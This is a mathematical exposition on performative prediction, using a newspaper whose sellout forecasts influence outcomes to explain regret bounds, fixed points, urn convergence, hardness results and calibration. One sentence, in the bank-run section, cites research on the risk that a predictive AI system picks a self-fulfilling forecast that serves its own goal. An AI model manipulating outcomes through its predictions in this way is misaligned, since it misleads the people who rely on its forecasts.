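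David Freedman's 1975 inequality uses the variance of each step. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) explains that this makes it sharper than Azuma–Hoeffding whenever the actual variance is far below the worst case. For the newspaper, the variance of the luck in week t is 4e_t²q_t(1 − q_t), which is at most e_t². Luck therefore matters little when forecasts are accurate, because the benchmark's forecast is almost the same and both lose about the same amount whatever happens.

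We can now derive a bound for a single record, using the form of Freedman's inequality in *Efficient Rate Optimal Regret for Adversarial Contextual MDPs Using Online Function Approximation* (2023). With probability at least 1 − δ (δ now being the chance of failure), the total luck in the newspaper's favour is at most

½ Σ e_t² + 2 ln(1/δ).

The total squared error equals the actual regret plus this luck. Moving the ½ Σ e_t² to the other side and doubling gives

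Σ e_t² ≤ 2 × (actual regret) + 4 ln(1/δ).

Accounting for luck therefore doubles the regret bound and adds a constant that does not depend on T. With δ = 0.01, the constant is 18.4. If readers ignore the forecasts and the probability is constant, the running mean's average error over 10,000 weeks is below 0.062 with probability at least 99%. For gradient descent with a regret bound of 300, the corresponding bound is 0.249.

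*Beyond UCB* (2020) proves an inequality of the same form, with 16 ln(2/δ) as the constant, for a learner that predicts the rewards of several actions and then chooses one. The inequality also serves to turn a guarantee about squared losses into one about the predictions' distance from the true averages.

Because a sum of squares cannot be negative, the inequality also implies that the actual regret is no lower than −9.2 with probability at least 99%. A newspaper might beat the induced probabilities by luck over a particular run of 10,000 concerts, but very rarely by more than 9.2 in total.

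The newspaper cannot calculate this regret from its own record because it does not know f. When the probability is constant, external regret provides an upper limit that the newspaper can calculate, but no such method exists in general. No score for a single concert can measure the squared error either, because the expected value of any such score is linear in q, while (p − q)² is quadratic in q.

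Two independent concerts with the same forecast p and the same induced probability q would be enough to estimate the squared error (p − q)² without bias. If their outcomes are y and y′, the product (p − y)(p − y′) has expected value (p − q)². This is our own example of an approach that Boeken and colleagues develop for forecasts that affect outcomes. They prove that proper scoring rules do not exist in general in that setting, and propose scoring forecasts with unbiased estimates of the divergence instead.

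### What external regret leaves out

External regret compares the newspaper with a fixed forecast u, which may be far from the induced probabilities q_t. Under the Brier score, u has an expected loss of (u − q_t)² + q_t(1 − q_t) in week t. The newspaper's expected loss includes the same variance term, so the term cancels, and the newspaper's expected regret against u for that week is (p_t − q_t)² − (u − q_t)².

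Take the induced probabilities that occurred, and judge every forecast by its expected loss given them. The best fixed forecast is then q̄, the average induced probability. Adding up the weeks and rearranging, we get

Σ (p_t − q_t)² = expected external regret + Σ (q̄ − q_t)².

An algorithm with low external regret thus controls only one of the two parts of the total squared error. The other part, the squared distance between the benchmark and the induced probabilities, is zero if the induced probability never changes, which is why the running mean's guarantee carried over easily to that case.

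The second part can be large even if forecasts affect no one. In the earlier example of concerts that alternate between selling out and not selling out, this part accounts for the whole error of a newspaper that always prints 0.5.

For the running mean under the self-defeating response, the decomposition accounts for all of the error. The best fixed forecast, 1/2, has a squared distance of 1/4 from the induced probability every week, or 2,500 over 10,000 weeks. The external regret adds only 3.68, for a total squared error of 2,503.68 and a typical error of 0.5004.

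Here the forecast completely determines the outcome, so a benchmark that reports the induced probability would have no loss. The newspaper's regret against it is therefore its whole loss, 2,503.68. The same record has linear regret against this benchmark and logarithmic regret against the other, and only the linear regret reflects the errors in the forecasts.

The mild response, f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, leads to a much better result. If a forecast is some distance from the fixed point 0.6, the induced probability is only 0.3 times as far from 0.6, while the prediction error is 0.7 times that distance. A fixed forecast of 0.6 would therefore have at most 9/49 of the newspaper's total squared error, and q̄ does at least as well as 0.6. The second part of the decomposition is then at most 9/49 of the total, so

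total squared error ≤ (49/40) × expected external regret.

For the running mean, the same comparison with a fixed forecast of 0.6 limits the expected total squared error to 12.5 over 10,000 weeks. A modest response by readers therefore raises the limit on the average error only slightly, from 0.032 when they ignore the forecasts to 0.035.

Sublinear external regret does not guarantee that prediction error vanishes, even when f is continuous and has a single fixed point. Consider the slightly stronger response f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, whose only fixed point is also 0.6. A newspaper that alternates between forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 induces probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, so every forecast is wrong by 0.1. The best fixed forecast, 0.6, is also 0.1 away from both probabilities, so the expected external regret is exactly zero. The running mean would not produce this record, because its forecasts move less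 and less as data accumulate, but sublinear external regret alone does not rule it out.

### Averages and single forecasts

Even a good bound on regret against the induced probability only weakly limits the error in any particular week. If R is 10.2 after 10,000 weeks, the expected number of forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more is at most 1,020. The limit is about 41 for errors of 0.5 or more, and about 10 for forecasts that are completely wrong, such as a forecast of 0 for a concert that is certain to sell out.

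These errors need not stop as the record grows. Suppose every concert is certain to sell out, and the newspaper prints 1 except in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it prints 0. It makes 100 completely wrong forecasts in 10,000 weeks and 1,000 in a million. Its regret grows only as √T and its average error tends to zero, but the completely wrong forecasts never stop. Logarithmic regret allows fewer of them, but still one each time the number of weeks roughly triples.

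The timing of the errors may matter more than their number. If the newspaper is accurate for ordinary concerts and badly wrong whenever a famous band comes to town, its average error can be tiny even though its forecasts fail the readers who most need them. A regret bound weights every week equally and does not identify which weeks had the errors.

The average guarantees that the forecast for a week drawn at random has an expected error of at most √(R/T). That bound may not hold for the latest forecast, or for a week that a reader picks because the concert is unusual.

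If the probability is constant, a reader can get around this by averaging all the printed forecasts, since the error of the average is never larger than the average error. This trick can fail when forecasts affect outcomes. In the bank-run example, Oesterheld and colleagues use the response

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A newspaper that alternates between forecasting a 0.1 and a 0.6 probability of a bank run is accurate every time. If it printed the average, 0.35, the actual probability would be about 0.30.

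## When repeated learning settles on an accurate forecast

A newspaper that knew the response function f could solve f(p) = p and print the solution, called a fixed point, every week with no prediction error. If it doesn't know f, it has to learn from outcomes that change whenever its forecast does. Its errors vanish if the forecasts settle on a fixed point. For a single yes-or-no event with a continuous response, they settle if the newspaper moves its forecast in smaller and smaller steps. With many events at once, the same methods can fail, and finding a fixed point may be intractable.

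### Does an accurate forecast exist?

Morgenstern's pessimism in 1928 came from an infinite regress. Suppose the newspaper knows how readers will react to its forecast and prints a corrected number. Readers then react to the corrected number, so it is wrong too, and so is the next correction. According to Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), this regress led to the belief that correct public forecasts might be impossible in the social sciences.

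The 1954 replies avoided the regress by considering all possible forecasts at once. Simon wrote about elections, where a published forecast can draw voters towards the likely winner or the underdog, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices. Both papers relied on continuity. As we saw earlier, the graph of a continuous f must meet the diagonal, the line where forecast and outcome are equal.

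If f has a jump, its graph can skip over the diagonal, as the self-defeating response does at 1/2. The argument also needs limits on the possible outcomes. If a price always ended up one dollar above its forecast, the response would be continuous but no forecast would be right. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public forecast, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

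Knowing that an accurate forecast exists is little help in finding it, and Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 papers left open the problem of how to find one. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to calculate the forecast, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast.

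The philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to mean that if successive corrections to a forecast converge, the forecaster eventually accounts for the public's reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake, because their theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists whether or not the corrections approach it. But a newspaper that doesn't know f has to find that forecast through a series of corrections, so it needs them to converge.

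### Retraining on the latest response

Buck's sequence of corrections resembles a common practice in machine learning. Developers deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to the data and deploy the new model. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues named this *repeated risk minimization*. A newspaper could do the same by printing p for long enough to measure f(p). Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast for an event with probability f(p) is f(p), so each round of retraining replaces p with f(p).

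Under the mild response, f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, retraining converges to the fixed point, 0.6. Starting from 0.9, the forecasts are 0.69, 0.627 and 0.608, and each round leaves 0.3 of the previous distance from 0.6. In general, retraining converges from any starting point if the slope of f is always between −c and c for some c below 1. If the slope is between −1 and 1 only at the fixed point, and f is smooth there, retraining converges when it starts close enough.

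Now suppose the town is full of people who hate crowds, and

f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p,

cut off at 0 and 1 so that it remains a probability. The only fixed point is 0.5. A newspaper that starts at 0.6 and retrains will print

0.6, 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Each correction overshoots 0.5, so the new forecast is 1.5 times as far from it on the other side. This distance grows until the forecasts reach the cut-offs at 0 and 1. From then on, a forecast of 1 guarantees that the concert won't sell out and a forecast of 0 guarantees that it will, so the prediction error is as large as it can be.

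Retraining also takes time, because the newspaper cannot observe f(p) directly. After 100 weeks at the same forecast, the share of sellouts typically differs from f(p) by about 0.05. Even under the mild response, retraining every 100 weeks would leave the forecasts fluctuating around 0.6 by about that much. The forecasts settle only if the newspaper waits longer and longer between changes.

### Averaging all the outcomes

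The running mean, which forecasts the share of earlier concerts that sold out, avoids both problems. Its expected change in week t is

(f(p_t) − p_t)/t.

This is the same correction as in retraining, divided by t. In the crowd-hating town, retraining overshoots because it removes 250% of the distance from 0.5. The running mean removes an expected 250%/t, which overshoots in the first two weeks but not after that. Suppose six of the first ten concerts sold out, so the forecast is 0.6. The expected distance from 0.5 is then about 0.077 after the eleventh concert and 0.016 after the twentieth.

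Probabilists study this process as an urn. A red ball goes into the urn for every sellout and a black ball for every other concert, so the newspaper's forecast is the share of red balls. If that share is p, the next ball is red with probability f(p). Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, proved that if f is continuous, however steep, the share of red balls converges with probability 1 to a fixed point of f.

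When f has several fixed points, the limit can depend on chance. Hill and colleagues showed that if f(p) is also strictly between 0 and 1 for every p, the share converges with positive probability to any fixed point where the slope of f is below 1, and with probability zero to one where the slope is above 1. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, explains the difference by which way the share tends to move. It tends to rise where f(p) is above p and fall where f(p) is below p. If the graph of f crosses the diagonal from above to below, the share therefore tends to move back towards the crossing from either side. If the graph crosses from below to above, the random outcomes always cause small deviations from the crossing, and these tend to grow.

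The result requires shrinking steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the steps never become too small to bring the running mean to a distant fixed point. The sum of the squares of these terms is finite, which limits the accumulated effect of chance.

In the crowd-hating town, 0.5 is the only fixed point, so the running mean converges to it. Although f reaches 0 and 1 in this example, the first part of the theorem is enough when there is a single fixed point. We calculate that after 10,000 concerts the forecast is typically about 0.0025 from 0.5 and the prediction error is about 0.006. Since f is continuous, the error tends to zero, and by the equivalence theorem regret against the induced probability is also sublinear.

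Convergence can be slow when readers tend to follow the forecast. For a response a + bp with b below 1, Franchini gives the limit as a/(1 − b) and shows that, apart from chance, the forecast's distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(1 − b). Under the mild response, b is 0.3, so ten times as many concerts reduce the distance by 80%. With f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, which also has its fixed point at 0.6, the reduction is only 21%. However, the prediction error in that case is only a tenth of the distance, so the newspaper can be accurate long before its forecast settles. A forecast of 0.5, for example, would be off by 0.01.

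A steep negative response has the opposite effect. Suppose f falls from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.4995 to 0.5005, a slope of −1,000. The theorem still applies, and after 10,000 concerts the forecast will be extremely close to 0.5. But the prediction error is about 1,001 times the forecast's distance from 0.5, and we calculate that it is still typically about 0.11. If f jumps, as in the self-defeating response, the error doesn't vanish even in the long run.

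In a borderline case, the graph of f touches the diagonal at some point p without crossing it. The share then drifts towards p on one side and away from it on the other. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* shows that whether the share can converge to p depends on whether the gap f(x) − x is more or less than half of the distance p − x as the share x approaches p. If it is less, the share may move towards p so slowly that it never overshoots. If it is more, chance eventually carries the share past p and it drifts away. When the curve is tangent to the diagonal, the drift is always weak enough that the share can converge to p, according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

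### Small gradient steps

Online gradient descent also moves the forecast towards f(p) on average. Under the Brier score with step size η, the expected next forecast is

p + 2η(f(p) − p),

unless the step leaves the interval from 0 to 1. With η = 1/2 the expected step is the same as in retraining, and with η = 1/(2t) the method is the running mean.

Close to a fixed point, each step multiplies the expected distance between the forecast and the fixed point by about 1 − 2η(1 − f′), where f′ is the slope of f there. If f′ is below 1, a small enough η keeps this factor between −1 and 1, however negative f′ is. In the crowd-hating town, f′ is −1.5, so η = 0.1 gives a factor of 0.5, and the expected forecast moves from 0.6 to 0.55 and then to 0.525. Retraining has a factor of −1.5, so its forecasts move away from the fixed point.

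Treutlein and Hudson prove a general version for strictly proper scoring rules. If f is continuously differentiable at the fixed point with a slope below 1, and the score has positive curvature there, then sufficiently small steps converge from any starting point close enough to the fixed point. Their proof assumes that the forecaster uses f(p) itself in each step. A newspaper sees only one random outcome per forecast, so with a constant step size η its forecast never settles completely. With η = 0.1 in the crowd-hating town, we calculate that the forecast keeps moving around 0.5, at a typical distance of 0.11. With η = 0.01 that distance falls to 0.03, but the forecast takes longer to get near 0.5. Shrinking the steps over time removes the remaining noise, as it does for the running mean.

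A public that does the opposite of what the newspaper predicts is therefore easier to learn about than it first appears, as long as its response is continuous. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion from a model of individual choices. In the model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as in traffic jams, while "trackers" follow the crowd, as in bank runs. People revise their expectations after every mistake, and correct public forecasts occur mostly in groups with a significant share of hermits. If everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling, and whether a forecast is correct depends on whether people believe the forecaster.

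### The bank run and the choice of fixed point

The bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues has three accurate forecasts. Recall that

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The slope at each fixed point is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of its signed distances from the other two. At 0.1, for instance, the slope is 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4.

| Fixed point | Slope of f | Probability induced by a forecast 0.01 higher | Direction of the next correction |
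|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.104 | Back towards 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.612 | Away from 0.6, towards 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.906 | Back towards 0.9 |

With exact retraining, the starting point decides everything. A newspaper that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Only a newspaper that starts at exactly 0.6 stays there. (Oesterheld and colleagues describe f as monotonic, but it falls very slightly between 0 and about 0.007. This makes no difference to the outcome.)

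For the running mean, chance also affects where the forecasts settle. Suppose the newspaper forecasts runs at a long series of similar banks and begins with 0.5. The first bank then has a run with probability 0.476. If the run happens, the second forecast is 1, and the second bank has a run with probability 0.946. If it does not, the second forecast is 0 and the probability is 0.081. Since f always lies between about 0.08 and 0.95, both parts of the urn theorem apply. The forecasts converge to 0.1 or 0.9, each with positive probability, and never to 0.6. Two newspapers with identical readers and methods could therefore settle on 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, and both forecasts would be accurate.

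The newspaper can weaken the influence of the first few banks by starting with imaginary past cases, such as ten runs in 100 banks. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) notes that adding a constant to the number of past cases does not affect the convergence result for smooth f, so the limit is still a fixed point where f has a slope of at most 1. The imaginary cases make the forecasts more likely to end up at the fixed point on the same side of 0.6 as the imaginary rate of runs.

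The running mean moves very slowly once many cases have accumulated. Franchini's equation for the average trajectory, which ignores chance, implies that a forecast of 0.5 after 100 banks takes about 100,000 banks to fall to 0.2. A record of 10,000 forecasts could therefore mislead us about where the process will end.

Prediction error does not indicate this, because f is close to the diagonal everywhere. The error is at most 0.081 for any forecast, and at most 0.054 for forecasts between 0.1 and 0.9. The expected Brier loss is also 0.09 at both possible endpoints, even though a 10% chance of a bank run is very different for depositors from a 90% chance.

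Treutlein and Hudson raise this issue for AI systems that answer questions about the future. They argue that letting the fixed point depend on the starting point and the learning procedure is safer than letting the system choose one that serves its own goal. They prefer cases with a single, safe fixed point.

### Many forecasts or many parameters

A real model usually has many parameters and makes predictions about many people. The analogue of a fixed point is a *performatively stable* model, one that no single alternative beats on the data it gives rise to. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the data do not respond too strongly. Their condition involves three quantities:

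- The sensitivity ε limits the response of the data. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most εd, measured by how far one would have to shift the data on average to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves.
- The curvature γ is the least rate at which the slope of the loss rises as the parameters move.

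Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof that retraining converges if ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Suppose two deployed models differ by d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss at any given model differs by at most βεd. The curvature is at least γ, so the best-fitting models for the two datasets differ by at most βεd/γ = ρd. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most ρ.

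For a single forecast under the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is the largest absolute slope of f. It is 0.3 under the mild response and 1.5 in the town whose residents hate crowds. Shrinking steps made the second case easy, but they may not help when there is more than one forecast.

Suppose the newspaper forecasts concerts at two halls, and readers respond to both numbers. Let u and v be the amounts by which the two forecasts exceed 0.5. The induced probabilities exceed 0.5 by

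1.2u − v and u + 1.2v,

again cut off so that they stay between 0 and 1. The only accurate pair of forecasts is 0.5 and 0.5. If the newspaper prints 0.6 and 0.5, the induced probabilities are 0.62 and 0.6, so small steps raise both forecasts. Near the fixed point the expected steps are proportional to 0.2u − v and u + 0.2v, which makes the forecasts spiral outwards. They end up circling the fixed point and the prediction error never vanishes.

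This cannot happen with a single event. If f rises above the diagonal to the right of a fixed point, it must meet the diagonal again by p = 1, and the forecasts can settle there instead. A newspaper with one forecast could also find a fixed point by repeated halving. It would measure f(0.5), then continue in the upper half if the result is above 0.5 and in the lower half if it is below. Ten rounds would narrow the location of a fixed point to an interval less than 0.001 wide. With many forecasts, knowing that one of them is too low does not rule out half of the possibilities.

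*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the stable model is *PPAD-complete* when ρ is even slightly above 1. This is strong evidence that no method can find it efficiently in general.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The standard example is a network of one-way paths. A short program gives the next and previous points for any point, and the solver knows where one path begins. That path must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end. Following the path always works, but the path may have exponentially many points. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and an efficient algorithm for it would solve every other problem in the class efficiently. The best-known case is finding a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nobody has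 found an efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems or proved that they require exponential time.

The hardness begins very close to ρ = 1 because of a simple construction. Take any hard fixed-point problem with a response T, and replace T(x) with

(1 − λ)x + λT(x).

The new response has the same fixed points. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most 3, then with λ = 0.01 the new response stretches them by a factor of at most 0.99 + 0.03 = 1.02. The problem remains hard because the gap between x and its response also shrinks by a factor of 100, so the solver needs 100 times the precision to find an equally good solution of the original problem. The same trade-off limits small gradient steps, which also stretch distances only slightly.

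For a quadratic loss and a linear response, Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a model stable to within 0.001 is already PPAD-hard when ρ is about 1.07. These hard cases closely resemble a newspaper that forecasts many events under the Brier score, where each event's probability depends on all the forecasts. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without assuming anything unproved about PPAD, that any algorithm may need to fit a model to data exponentially many times. For a precision of ε, an efficient algorithm exists if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than a constant multiple of ε⁴.

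These are worst-case results, so a particular model with ρ above 1 may still be easy to stabilise. They also apply only to finding a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo avoid them by letting the forecaster choose at random from a mixture of models.

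## From swap regret to calibration

Forecasts that never settle on a fixed point can still be useful if they are *calibrated*, so that readers can take the numbers at face value. Of the weeks in which the newspaper prints 0.7, about 70% should end with a sellout, and likewise for every other number it prints. Low swap regret guarantees calibration because, under the Brier score, swap regret equals squared calibration error. Low external regret does not guarantee it.

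### Measuring calibration error

Suppose the newspaper has used three forecast values over 40 weeks:

| Forecast | Weeks | Sellouts | Share sold out | Gap | Weeks × gap | Weeks × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The *absolute calibration error* is the total of the sixth column, 3, or 0.075 a week. The *squared calibration error* is the total of the last column, 0.5, or 0.0125 a week. In symbols, let n_p be the number of weeks with forecast p and s_p the share of those weeks that ended in a sellout. The two errors are

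Σ n_p |p − s_p| and Σ n_p (p − s_p)²,

where each sum runs over the forecast values.

To see why the squared error equals swap regret, take the ten weeks with a forecast of 0.2. Suppose a rule replaces 0.2 by some other number r in all of them. The loss on those weeks becomes

n_p (r − s_p)² + n_p s_p(1 − s_p),

by the same algebra that gave the expected Brier loss, with the observed share in place of the true probability. The best replacement is therefore r = s_p. It reduces the loss by n_p (p − s_p)², which is exactly what these weeks contribute to the squared calibration error. The swap benchmark makes the best replacement for every forecast value, so adding up the savings gives

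swap regret = squared calibration error.

In the table, replacing 0.2 with 0.4 lowers the loss from 2.8 to 2.4, and replacing 0.8 with 0.7 lowers it from 2.2 to 2.1, for a total reduction of 0.5. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to turn swap-regret algorithms into calibrated forecasters. The identity extends to other proper scoring rules if the rule's Bregman divergence replaces the squared gap. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) works with the logarithmic score, where the divergence is Kullback–Leibler.

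The absolute error follows from the squared error by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Write each term n_p |p − s_p| as √n_p times √n_p |p − s_p|. The inequality then gives

Σ n_p |p − s_p| ≤ √(Σ n_p) × √(Σ n_p (p − s_p)²) = √(T × squared calibration error).

For the 40 weeks, the right-hand side is 4.47 and the actual absolute error is 3. The squared error also never exceeds the absolute error, because no gap is larger than 1. Together, these two bounds imply that if either error is sublinear, the other is too.

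### What low external regret can hide

The same 40 weeks have almost no external regret. The concert sold out 21 times, so the best fixed forecast is 0.525, with a loss of 9.975. The newspaper lost 10. Its external regret is 0.025, a twentieth of its swap regret. The two are related by

external regret = squared calibration error − Σ n_p (s_p − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the overall share of sellouts. Meteorologists call the last term *resolution*. It is large when the forecasts sort the concerts into groups with very different sellout rates, and a newspaper with enough resolution can be badly calibrated and still beat every fixed forecast.

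*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. Half of all concerts sell out, and a newspaper forecasts each week's concert as 1 (sellout) or 0 (not). It correctly forecasts 80% of the sellouts and 80% of the other concerts. Over 10,000 weeks its total squared loss is 2,000, while the best fixed forecast, 1/2, loses 2,500, so the newspaper's external regret is −500. Yet concerts with a forecast of 1 sell out only 80% of the time, and those with a forecast of 0 sell out 20% of the time. The squared calibration error is 400 and the absolute error is 2,000. Both grow in proportion to the number of weeks, T.

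### Why calibrated forecasts need chance

No deterministic method can guarantee calibration against every sequence of outcomes. An opponent who knows the method and controls the outcomes can work out each forecast in advance and give the self-defeating response. Every forecast value then has a sellout rate of 0 or 1, at least 1/2 away from the forecast, so the squared calibration error is at least T/4. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026) note the same limit for swap regret in general in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*.

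The solution is to draw the forecast at random. The opponent may know the method, the past and even the probabilities for this week's draw, but not the number drawn. The newspaper could ensure this by keeping the forecast in a sealed envelope until the concert is over, and we assume it does until the next section.

*Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) summarises an argument by Sergiu Hart that calibration is then possible. Suppose the opponent had to announce the probability of a sellout first. The newspaper could print that probability, rounded to a value on some grid, and its only calibration errors would come from rounding and luck. The real opponent announces nothing, but the minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that a player who can randomise does just as well moving first as moving second. Some randomised method must therefore do as well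 without the announcement, though the argument gives no practical way to find it.

### One learner for each forecast value

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated against arbitrary outcomes. A later construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour builds such a forecaster from algorithms for external regret. Suppose the newspaper prints only multiples of 0.1. It gives each of the 11 values its own learner, whose job is to find the best single replacement for that value. Each week then goes as follows:

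1. Every learner recommends a number. If the learner for 0.4 recommends 0.43, which is not on the grid, the newspaper treats this as 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.3.
2. The newspaper finds a set of probabilities for the 11 values that the recommendations would leave unchanged.
3. It draws its forecast with those probabilities.
4. After the concert, every learner receives the outcome, weighted by the probability that its own value had in the draw.

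Step 2 chooses the probability of printing each forecast so that following the learners' recommendations would leave those probabilities unchanged. Suppose only 0.4 and 0.5 are in play. The learner for 0.4 recommends moving to 0.5 with probability 0.3, and the learner for 0.5 recommends 0.49, which means moving to 0.4 with probability 0.1. The newspaper should then print 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4, because the recommendations would move 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.075 of the probability up and 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.075 down. Such a balance always exists because every Markov chain with finitely many states has a stationary distribution.

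Because of the balance, the newspaper's forecast has the same distribution as one chosen by drawing a forecast and then following its learner's advice. The newspaper's expected loss therefore equals the expected loss from following the learners' advice. Each learner has low external regret, so its advice does nearly as well as the best single replacement for its value, and the best replacements for all the values make up the swap benchmark. The newspaper's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of the learners' external regrets, plus any extra loss from rounding.

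We can put numbers on this if each learner uses a weighted version of the running mean. A learner whose draws had a total probability of W over the whole record, with W at least 1, has regret of at most 1 + ln W. With a grid of m equal steps, splitting a recommendation between its two neighbours adds at most 1/(4m²) to the expected loss each week. For 10,000 weeks we get:

| Grid | Learners' total regret | Cost of rounding | Bound on squared calibration error |
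|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 0.2 | 51 | 100 | 151 |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 86 | 25 | 111 |
| Multiples of 0.01 | 565 | 0.25 | 565 |

A fine grid gives a worse guarantee because each of its many learners has data from too few concerts. The best number of steps grows roughly as T^(1/3), and so does the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. Fishelson and colleagues reached this rate in 2025. The standard method, which treats every grid value as an unrelated action, would give a weaker bound of about √T. The improvement comes from the curvature of the Brier score, which keeps each learner's regret logarithmic.

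This guarantee applies to the probabilities in step 3. If the newspaper gives 0.4 a probability of 1/4 in some week, that week counts as a quarter of a forecast of 0.4. Readers can check only the numbers the newspaper drew. Luo and colleagues proved later in 2025 that a forecaster can achieve the T^(1/3) rate, up to logarithmic factors, for those numbers too.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the squared error is 111, the absolute error is at most about 1,050, or 0.105 a week. That is about the same as the grid spacing, so 10,000 concerts are not many for this purpose.

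### The T^(2/3) rate for absolute error

The absolute error involves a similar trade-off. If the newspaper spreads T forecasts over m values, it uses each value about T/m times. Luck typically changes the number of sellouts among T/m concerts by something like √(T/m), and over all m values this adds up to √(mT). Rounding can make each forecast wrong by about 1/m, or T/m in total. Zhang gives the balance between the two terms as

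√(mT) + T/m.

The terms are equal when the number of forecast values, m, is T^(1/3), and each term is then T^(2/3). For T = 10,000 weeks, ignoring constants, m is about 22 and each term is about 464.

The squared error has a lower rate because both terms shrink when we square the gaps. Luck then contributes about 1 for each forecast value, however often the newspaper uses it, so about m in total. Rounding contributes T/m². With m = T^(1/3), both terms are about T^(1/3).

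For more than two decades, nobody knew whether any method could beat T^(2/3) for absolute error. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* that one could. They did so by studying a board game based on earlier work by Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant. The cells of the board represent forecast values, increasing from left to right. A plus in a cell means that concerts with that forecast sold out more often than predicted, and a minus means less often. One player, acting as the opponent, points to an empty cell. The other, acting as the newspaper, must put a plus or a minus there, but may first erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to the right.

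Erasing a sign represents correcting an old error. Suppose concerts with a forecast of 0.6 have sold out too often, and the next concert has a 0.4 probability of selling out. The newspaper can print 0.6 again, which tends to bring the sellout rate for that forecast back down. If the second player can always keep the number of signs after n rounds on n cells to about n^(1−ε), then a forecaster exists with an absolute error of about T^(2/3−ε/18). Dagan and colleagues found such a strategy for some positive ε but did not calculate the value of ε.

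*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) has since given the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constants, the bound for 10,000 weeks falls from 464 to 448, and the new bound would be half the old one only after about 10^81 weeks. The proof uses the minimax theorem, so it does not provide an efficient algorithm either. Zhang gives an efficient algorithm that beats T^(2/3), although its running time grows slightly faster than T^3.5.

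No method can get as low as √T, the usual rate for external regret. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that an opponent can force the absolute error up to at least order T^0.528. Dagan and colleagues raised this exponent to 0.54389, using an opponent that doesn't need to see the newspaper's past forecasts. The true exponent therefore lies between 0.544 and 0.663. For 10,000 weeks, this gives an absolute error between 150 and 448, again ignoring constants.

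### Nearly calibrated forecasts

Tiny changes to forecasts can greatly increase calibration error. Suppose exactly half of 10,000 concerts sell out and the newspaper prints 0.5 every week. Its calibration error is zero. If it instead adds a different number below 0.001 to each forecast, the changes are too small to matter to readers. But every forecast value now occurs only once, with an outcome of 0 or 1, so the absolute calibration error jumps to about 5,000.

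Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, study the *calibration distance*, which avoids this problem. It is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight, and in this example it is at most 10. According to Luo and colleagues, forecasters can keep it to order √T, below the limit for absolute error. Much of the difficulty of absolute calibration therefore comes from requiring forecasts to be right at each exact value.

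### More than two outcomes

Suppose the newspaper forecasts which of d bands will win a prize, so each forecast is a list of d probabilities. The grid needs far more points because it has to cover every combination of probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the T^(2/3) rate means that it takes about 1/ε³ rounds to reach an average absolute error of ε. With d outcomes, the number of rounds the classical method needs grows like 1/ε raised to a multiple of d.

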